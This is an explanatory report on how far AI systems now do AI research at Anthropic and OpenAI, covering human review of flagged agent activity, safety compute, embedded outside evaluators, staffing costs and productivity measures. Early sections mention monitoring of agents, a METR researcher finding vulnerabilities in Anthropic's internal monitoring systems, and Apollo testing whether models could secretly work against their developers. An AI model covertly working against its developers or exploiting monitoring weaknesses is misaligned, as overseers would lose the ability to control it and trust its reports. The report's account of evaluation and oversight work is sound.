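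Each week, software picks out roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. If each case took four hours, the 50 cases would keep five people busy full-time. If people instead spent ten minutes on each of the 100,000 records, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers.

Some of this work requires a quick response at any hour. Fortune reports that OpenAI has introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes more than four full-time staff.

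According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic also measured how much compute it gives to safety work, which includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Between 13 and 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and about 12% of that used for the AI-driven part of that research and development. Anthropic argues that compute is one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

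Business Today summarises Anthropic's caveats about these figures. Anthropic calls them conservative estimates, and companies have no standard method for producing them. Using AI systems to assess AI-generated work is also risky. The main caveat is that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work, because some of that work depends more on human expertise. If safety researchers each used a quarter as much compute as other researchers, a 6% share of compute would mean that about 20% of researchers worked on safety. The measurement also covers only one week, and Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down development.

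### Evaluators inside the companies

Toner and colleagues pointed out in January 2026 that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but belong to an outside organisation, could reduce that dependence. In September, Anthropic promised them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

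In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report. The researchers can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company may remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them.

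Six people are a large commitment for METR, which had about 30 staff in April, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* METR gets most of its money from philanthropy and receives free computing credits from AI companies. Most of the other evaluators are also small non-profits, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to fund them as demand grows.

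Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and Faculty were still working out how much access Faculty would have and how it would report its findings. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue against such ties.

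OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in July and August. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, sent one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments:

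- Apollo Research is assembling a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to help monitor and debug training runs.

These arrangements give evaluators much less access than employees have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but objects that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, can talk only to certain staff and won't check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality.

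Employees may also hesitate to help outsiders. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### Will oversight still need people?

One view is that human work will move towards oversight as agents do more of everything else. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, models design their own successors, compute determines the pace of development, and people shift to oversight and verification. The backlog of RL environments is small-scale evidence for this view, because producing more environments created more decisions for people.

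The opposing view is that agents will also do most of the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a milder scenario in which people still set the direction of research, but a company of 100 does the work of 100,000. Those 100 people couldn't inspect all that work themselves. Anthropic already uses its models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where agents run, and software reviews infrastructure code before it goes into use. The compute figures also fit this view, since safety work makes up a larger share of AI-driven research than of research as a whole, though one week of data is weak evidence.

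AI will probably do most of the routine checks, but the hours people spend on oversight will also depend on how many agents there are and how often cases are escalated to people. If Anthropic had ten times as many agents and escalated cases at the same rate, people would receive 500 a week instead of 50. If the rate also fell by 90%, they would still receive 50.

Independent review looks harder to automate. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer's own model might have found them too, but outsiders would have less reason to trust its report. People also have to take responsibility for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

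Chan and colleagues propose tracking whether oversight keeps pace with automation. Anthropic's figures on cases and compute are a start, but counting the hours people spend on oversight would test more directly whether this part of the human work is growing.

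## How many people of each kind do the developers employ, and what do they cost?

Outsiders have to use headcounts, job advertisements, company accounts and the credits in technical reports to estimate how many people do each kind of work. The accounts became much more useful in autumn 2026, when Anthropic disclosed its finances before selling shares to the public. OpenAI hasn't done so yet, and Google and Meta report their AI work as part of much larger businesses.

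### Roles and titles

| Role | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Research scientist | Proposes new methods, designs experiments and interprets the results |
| Research engineer | Turns ideas into working experiments and gets them to run at larger sizes |
| Infrastructure engineer | Keeps the clusters, training software and live service running |
| Data specialist | Finds, filters and buys training material, and manages outside suppliers |
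| Safety researcher | Tests models for dangerous behaviour and develops safeguards |
| Product engineer or manager | Turns a model into an app or service and decides what it should offer |
| Policy specialist | Writes rules for using the model and deals with governments |

OpenAI, Anthropic and several younger companies give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, used it decades earlier. The title suits work in which one person may propose an idea, write the code and track down a fault in the cluster, and it avoids ranking scientists above engineers. However, outsiders can't tell from it whether someone designs training methods or maintains the chat app.

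### Who appears in a model's credits?

Some technical reports end with a list of the people who worked on the model. The table gives approximate counts for four of them.

| Model | Year | Names | How the developer grouped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | about 280 | By function, such as pre-training, vision, evaluation and deployment |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | more than 500 | By share of the project's duration that each person worked on it |
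| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | about 200 | Research and engineering, data annotation, business and compliance |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | more than 3,000 | Mostly one long list |

OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 gives the best view of how the work is divided. Under pre-training, it has separate headings for data, distributed training, hardware correctness and "training run babysitting". One person can appear under several headings, so adding up the groups overcounts people. The list also includes people who worked on legal matters, communications and security, whom a count of researchers would exclude.

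DeepSeek listed about three-quarters of its credited contributors under research and engineering. It also credited about 30 data annotators, whereas American developers usually leave that work to outside contractors and don't name them. Meta grouped its Llama 3 contributors by how long they had worked on the project, not by function. Core contributors had worked on it for at least two-thirds of its duration, and the others for at least a fifth.

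The length of a contributor list doesn't reliably show how much work a model took. Gemini 2.5's list is 15 times as long as DeepSeek-V3's, but Google credits people very broadly, and its report covers several models. Each company decides whom to credit, and a person listed may have worked on the model for two years or a few weeks. The lists are most useful for showing which kinds of work a developer considered part of building the model.

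### Headcounts and job advertisements

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That is a net gain of roughly 200 people a month. The total includes sales and operations staff, so the number of people who build models is much smaller.

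The headcount leaves out contractors at data suppliers. Mercor alone has nearly six times as many contractors working in a typical week as Anthropic has employees, though those contractors also serve other developers.

Accounts for national subsidiaries show where a company is hiring. In 2024, Anthropic's British staff grew from six to 43 and OpenAI's from 19 to 55, according to City AM's *Anthropic*, which drew on documents filed with the UK's company register. These offices are small, and the totals don't show how many of the staff did research.

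Job advertisements give more detail about the skills a company wants, but one advertisement may lead to several hires or none. A job advertised as "member of technical staff" may involve research, engineering or both. Applications for American work visas are firmer evidence because they concern particular people and state a salary. However, they cover only staff who need a visa, and usually leave out shares and bonuses.

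### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

A US company must file a prospectus, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so its figures are more reliable than leaks or interviews. But accountants group costs into categories that suit investors, and those categories don't match the stages of building a model.

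Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. This figure is calculated backwards from *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026), a finance newsletter post that recalculated Anthropic's profit margin as if half of its R&D spending were a cost of serving customers. Anthropic books model development as R&D, so the total includes chips, staff and other research costs.

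Anthropic has to keep spending on staff and chips to develop its next model, even after a successful release, because most of its revenue comes from recent models. OnlyCFO points out that models released in the previous six months produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A software company can often earn revenue from a finished product for years.

Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, about 15% of its revenue. In the third quarter, it spent $1.711 billion, up from $489 million a year earlier. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) divides the third-quarter figure by 5,300 people to get about $322,000 each for the quarter, or $107,000 a month.

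That average is much higher than most employees' pay because it includes benefits and payroll taxes, and about $1.1 billion of the quarterly total was stock. Without the stock, the cost is about $115,000 per person for the quarter, or $460,000 a year. Stock also raises the average in the British accounts, where Anthropic's staff cost almost £560,000 each in 2024, 40% of it in share-based payments.

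OpenAI has not published a comparable document. It filed confidentially and has put off its listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The published summary doesn't list staff costs separately, but they were probably much smaller than the payment to Microsoft.

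### Do people or chips cost more?

In 2024, Ben Cottier and his co-authors estimated that staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing several leading models, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The rest went to hardware and electricity. The estimates relied partly on contributor lists, so they share those lists' weaknesses.

Anthropic's personnel cost for the whole company was about $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. Tom's Hardware estimated its research compute for the same period at $5.9 billion or more. For a rough comparison, the next table gives staff cost as a share of staff cost and research compute combined. It treats every employee as a researcher, so the shares are upper limits.

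| Treatment of stock | Staff cost | Staff share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | $0.9 billion | 13% |
| Included as Anthropic reported it | $3.1 billion | 34% |
| With a further $2.9 billion for restricted stock | $6.0 billion | 50% |

The last row includes restricted stock units, promises of shares that employees receive once they meet certain conditions. Some of the units also depended on the company going public, so Anthropic had not yet recorded their cost. International Business Times UK reports that completing the share sale on 30 June would have added $2.9 billion to its recorded costs at once. Part of that sum relates to work done before 2026, so 50% is probably too high even as an upper limit.

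If half of the reported personnel cost went to research, staff would account for about 21% of the combined total. That is below Cottier's range, which suggests that chips have become a larger part of the cost. The evidence doesn't settle this, because Cottier studied individual models and Anthropic's figures cover a whole company. A rising share price can also make the same employees look much more expensive from one year to the next.

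Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or 58% of its operating expenses. That was about three times as much as in 2024.

Some of the compute now goes to running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. According to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), the value of this use at customer prices first exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock, in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

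This doesn't mean that Anthropic spent more on Claude than on salaries in April. The company keeps about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, so $100 million of internal use might cost only around $15 million to run. The higher figure still partly reflects revenue Anthropic gave up, because it has had more demand than its chips could meet, and chips used internally couldn't serve paying customers.

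### What do the pay offers suggest?

Visa filings from 2025 give an idea of ordinary salaries for technical staff at these companies. The table uses figures that Business Insider collected and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* summarised.

| Company | Technical staff in the filings | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29 | $200,000–$530,000 |
| Anthropic | 14 | $300,000–$690,000 |
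| Thinking Machines Lab | 4 | $450,000–$500,000 |

These filings predate Meta's hiring campaign that summer. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that the very large packages were for a small number of senior roles and were not simple signing bonuses. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, so his figure is poor evidence of what a typical researcher could expect.

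By November 2026, many Anthropic employees held shares worth far more than any salary in the visa filings. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) valued the company's outstanding staff options and stock awards at $232.5 billion, using the offer price of $83 a share. That is an average of nearly $44 million per employee, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options.

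Individual holdings varied widely around the average. According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each and about 2,800 held more than $10 million. By that estimate, slightly more than half of the staff held more than $10 million, so the typical holding was probably well below $44 million.

Joining early mattered more than seniority. Hill.com's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 would probably do considerably better than a senior one who joined in early 2026. At $83 a share, $1 million of shares bought at $2.91, the average exercise price of staff options, would be worth about $28.5 million. The same investment at $25.91, the price in an April 2026 share sale, would be worth $3.2 million.

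Shares also make it expensive to leave. At the end of June, Anthropic's employees couldn't yet use about half of their options by value, and people who resign usually lose those. Benson said that very few people leave the company. A rival hiring an Anthropic employee may have to match what that person would give up, which raises the offer even if other people could do the job equally well.

The largest offers make more sense for people who direct a lot of compute. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 researchers. At the rate of spending in the first half of 2026, each would have about $12 million of research compute a year, including a share of the final training runs. Someone who got 10% more out of that compute would add about $1.2 million of value a year, close to the average personnel cost including stock. Someone whose decisions got 2% more out of a $1 billion budget would add $20 million.

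High pay for a few people may reflect a scarcity of judgement and of experience with very large training runs, but it doesn't show a general shortage of people who can write machine-learning code. Companies may also pay this much for what a new hire knows about a competitor's methods, or because they have raised a lot of money and believe they are in a race.

### Why do core teams stay small?

A company with billions of dollars could hire thousands more researchers, but they would all need chips. In Business Insider's *I work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs and used to be at OpenAI*, a researcher says that large technology companies can usually keep hiring and give each person a small piece of a task. At a frontier developer, the researcher says, "as soon as you have a lot of people, the compute gets divided", and soon nobody has enough compute to do anything.

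Suppose a team of ten has enough compute for 400 full trials, or 40 per person. If the team grows to 20 people with the same compute, it can still run only 400 trials, or 20 per person. It will find more improvements only if the new people choose better ideas, stop bad experiments sooner or make the code more efficient. If they choose worse ideas than the original ten, the team will find fewer improvements than before and spend more on wages.

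The researcher also says that people work on weaknesses in the current version of a model that the next version may not have, so a solution that misses its deadline may be useless. Work that looks like a day's job can take a week because so much is unknown. That makes it hard to divide a project into pieces and assign them months in advance. The researcher says that people need to communicate quickly and directly, which works best with few layers of management.

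This is one person's account, but it fits the financial figures and explains how Anthropic could grow more than fivefold while keeping its core research groups small. Extra salespeople don't need a share of the experiment cluster, and neither do many of the people who manage data suppliers, write policy or protect the company's systems. The limit is also less strict for researchers who study small models or make existing code more efficient, since they may free more compute than they use.

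### What companies could publish

Anthropic doesn't publish salary information, according to TechRadar. Tom's Hardware reports that the company treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Without those details, outsiders can't calculate how much compute an average researcher has or how many people work on each stage of a model.

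Chan and colleagues propose several measures that would fill some of the gaps. One is the number and seniority of AI researchers at each company, and how widely their performance varies. Companies could estimate performance from salaries or from the compute budgets they assign to people. A fall in headcount might suggest automation, while a widening gap in performance might mean that some researchers benefit much more from AI tools than others. Pay would be a misleading measure of performance unless it excluded gains that depend on when someone joined, as the Anthropic share figures show.

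They also want companies to use automatic time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their time among activities. This would take more effort than counting staff, and companies would have to protect employees' privacy, but it could reveal changes that a headcount would miss. For example, if an engineer went from 25 hours of coding and five of checking each week to five of coding and 25 of checking, the company would still report one engineer at the same salary.

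Capital share is the percentage of AI research and development spending that goes to compute. Chan and colleagues suggest that a rising share could be a sign of automation, because a company would be relying more on machines and less on labour. On the figures above, Anthropic's capital share in the first half of 2026 was at least 61%. If the company had recorded the extra $2.9 billion of restricted stock as R&D, the same calculation would give 47%, even though the people, chips and work would be the same. The share could also rise without automation if chips became more expensive or the company decided to train a larger model.

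They therefore recommend using several measures together. They also propose tracking how companies distribute compute across research activities, which could show whether more of it was going to AI systems that work inside the company. They consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Some of the figures would be commercially sensitive, so governments could collect them in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry. Independent researchers could also estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources.

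## How much of the work do AI systems already do?

An engineer who has handed most of the coding to an agent still counts as one employee in the company's accounts, so outsiders rely on other measures to see how the work has changed. These range from counts of code to controlled trials, and most of the figures come from companies that sell the agents.

### Who writes the code?

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared software. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Google's figure is 75%, though the two companies may count AI-written code differently.

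These percentages measure who wrote the code, but not who decided what to write or how long people spent checking it. They also don't measure how much coding people have given up, because the total has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote a fifth of that, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before. The real figure is probably lower, since Claude's share was above 80%, and it must vary a lot between people. One employee, for example, had not written any code for about five months.

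Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". An agent may write 300 lines to do what a careful engineer would do in 100, which triples the count and leaves colleagues with more to read and maintain. When code takes less effort to write, people also take on jobs that were not worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers benefited, but Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save anyone four years of work.

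Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though they didn't all agree. The company now has Claude review every proposed code change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which makes it a useful extra check.

### How often do agents succeed?

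A better measure is how often the agent completes the task it was given. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions into four levels of difficulty, and at the hardest level the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of those sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections.

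Another Claude model judges whether the agent succeeded. That model may miss the same faults as the agent, and some faults appear only after the session has ended. The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks, which changes over time. If engineers stop delegating the jobs Claude tends to fail, the rate will rise even if the model is no better. If they give a better model harder jobs, the rate will understate the improvement.

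Anthropic's training-code task avoids these problems because it gives every new model the same job and times the resulting code. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster.

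A developer can't expect gains of that size on its real training runs. The test's starting code must have been very inefficient, whereas Meta's engineers already had Llama 3 running at up to 43% of the chips' theoretical speed, so even perfect code could have made the same calculations only about 2.3 times faster. The human figure covers one working day, and a person with a month might do much better. The test does show that agents have become extremely good at work with a fixed goal and a result that a program can measure.

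### What does a time horizon measure?

METR has an outside measure of how difficult a task agents can manage, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

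Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, according to Anthropic's summary of these results. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The length of task that models can complete used to double every seven months, but more recently it has doubled roughly every four. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's set of tasks can reliably measure.

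A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the agent can be trusted with everything shorter. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A curve of the usual shape through those two points is

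chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 289 minutes)^0.58)

On this curve, doubling the length of a task from 289 minutes lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%. But the chance reaches 90% only when the task is as short as seven minutes. An engineer who can tolerate only a few failures will therefore delegate tasks much shorter than 289 minutes, or check the results carefully.

METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew in advance which tasks the agent would always complete could hand them over with little supervision.

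The tasks are also easier to hand over than most work inside a company. They come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier projects, and have answers that a program can score. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when the scoring covers the quality of the whole piece of work. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues caution that benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI has taken over.

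### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure the work itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude evaluator gave ratings on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

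The table shows the August results. The last two shares follow from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

| Level | Share of AI R&D work |
|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | None |
| 4, leads | 26% |
| 3, collaborates | More than 64% |
| 0 to 2, from no use to assistance | Less than 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The 26% is the share of the work that Claude led, not the share it did. Claude also did large chunks of the work at level 3, and people still supervised the work at level 4. The rise since February may look more sudden than the change in people's working days, because a task counts only once it moves from level 3 to level 4. For example, an agent might have done 70% of the work on each of 25 tasks out of 100 in February but needed a person to join the pieces together.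 If it did 85% by August and joined the pieces itself, the share of tasks that AI leads would have risen from zero to 25%, although the agent's part in each had grown by only 15 percentage points.

The sample is probably uneven too. Work that leaves a written record is easier to find than a decision two researchers make in conversation. The records also come from a month when agents were already busy, so they may include many small tasks that people would never have created. The index uses Claude to judge Claude, and nobody can tell from the published percentage whether this makes the ratings too generous or too strict. Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and plans to let independent evaluators verify them.

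One percentage for the whole company doesn't show which of the 378 categories score high. The best clues are that the ZGCM-1 team rated AI higher for running experiments than for designing the model, and that OpenAI's breakdown of its own agents' work suggests the same pattern.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own metrics, as Fortune (2026) points out.

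OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to break down the amount of text its agents produced. In January, the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, though planning was still rare. The amount of text is a poor guide to importance, because an agent may write thousands of lines to set up an experiment that a research lead can cancel with one sentence.

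Some of OpenAI's most useful evidence is that its researchers asked people for help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI doesn't think they moved to another channel staffed by people. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge, and it suggests that agents have taken over part of the troubleshooting.

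By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. This ratio doesn't show how much work the agents did, because an agent that succeeds may do a day's human work in an hour or two, while one that is stuck can run all day and produce nothing. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

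The number of experiments per person running them also reached a record in August. OpenAI says this rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, but notes that researchers also had much more compute than in 2025. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the extra experiments came from the agent and how many from the extra compute.

The agents still needed a lot of help. OpenAI used another AI system to classify tasks by outcome and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI counts such a task as a success, but Anthropic's session measure might count it as a failure because somebody had to correct the agent. The two companies' success rates are therefore not comparable.

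Frequent intervention is consistent with the claim to have built an "intern", since human interns also need guidance. But four to eight hours is shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Researchers who delegate a three-day task will probably need to step in several times.

### How much do people think AI helps them?

None of these measures shows what the same people would have achieved without AI. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to estimate this. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

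Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed a broader group of 349 researchers, engineers and managers in technical jobs. Respondents thought that in March 2026 their work was twice as valuable as it would have been without AI, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5 times a year later. They were estimating value rather than output, and somebody who produces four times as much code may add far less than four times as much value if the extra code does less important things.

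By October, estimates at Anthropic were much higher. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports on informal Slack polls about the company's most capable internal model.

| Who answered | When | Estimated gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers in METR's survey, looking back | March 2025 | 1.3 times the value |
| The same workers | March 2026 | 2 times the value |
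| Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | about 4 times the output |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | a few months before October 2026 | about 6 times the productivity |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | October 2026 | about 12 times the productivity |

METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a more formal staff survey as a "no". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took expected corrections into account, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the evidence but still called for a better survey.

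### What happened when METR tested developers?

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

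The trial is good evidence against taking self-estimates at face value. It is much weaker evidence about AI research in late 2026, because the tools dated from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had little to add. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the 2026 survey, and METR suspects this was because they had past results like these in mind.

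When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who refuse are probably those who benefit most. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers and makes no difference to five others, so the true average saving is 25%. If four of the first five drop out, the trial will find an average saving of only 8%.

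METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was no longer clear how long each task took. If somebody supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks, timing each task separately may record three hours of work, even though the person worked for only one. METR concluded that the data were unreliable, though its conversations with participants suggested that AI was probably speeding them up more than it had a year earlier.

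A trial on frontier research would face the same difficulties, and a developer in a race would be reluctant to take agents away from half of its staff. METR has instead examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its employees. In November, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, far less than the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. That fits the automation index, but outsiders can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

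## Can AI systems choose research directions and judge results?

New employees at Anthropic usually carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With more experience, they may be given only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out the method themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic uses this progression to describe Claude's progress. It is also a good way to sort the evidence on AI research, because success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next.

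| Ability | What people supply | What the AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an experiment | The goal, the method and the measure of success | How to write, run and fix the code |
| Designing an approach | The goal and usually a way to score results | Which methods to try and what the results mean |
| Choosing the goal | A field and a budget | Which questions are worth answering |

Agents are already very good at carrying out experiments. Anthropic says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people on well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and judging their results, matters less for carrying them out.

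### Picking the next step in an investigation

Anthropic looked through coding sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as a model's poor score on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Several Claude models then saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%.

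Selecting moments when the researcher went wrong favors any alternative to the researcher's choice. Suppose a researcher and an AI model each pick a sound next step half the time. If the judge picks at random whenever both choices are sound or both are poor, the model will win 75% of the moments when the researcher chose badly and 25% of those when the researcher chose well.

As a check, Anthropic ran the second kind of comparison on 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, more than two-thirds of all moments would have to be detours for its suggestions to be better overall than the researchers' choices, and researchers who went wrong that often would get very little done.

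A Claude model judging other Claude models may rate a familiar style of reasoning more highly, though the 20% result makes blanket favouritism unlikely. The judge can also see how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so a suggestion that would have failed for some unforeseen reason can still look sensible. The check doesn't remove this problem, because in it the judge can see that the researcher's move worked.

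The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments and the method stayed the same. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The goal was fixed in every session, so the test covers only the design of an approach, one step at a time.

### Designing an approach to a fixed goal

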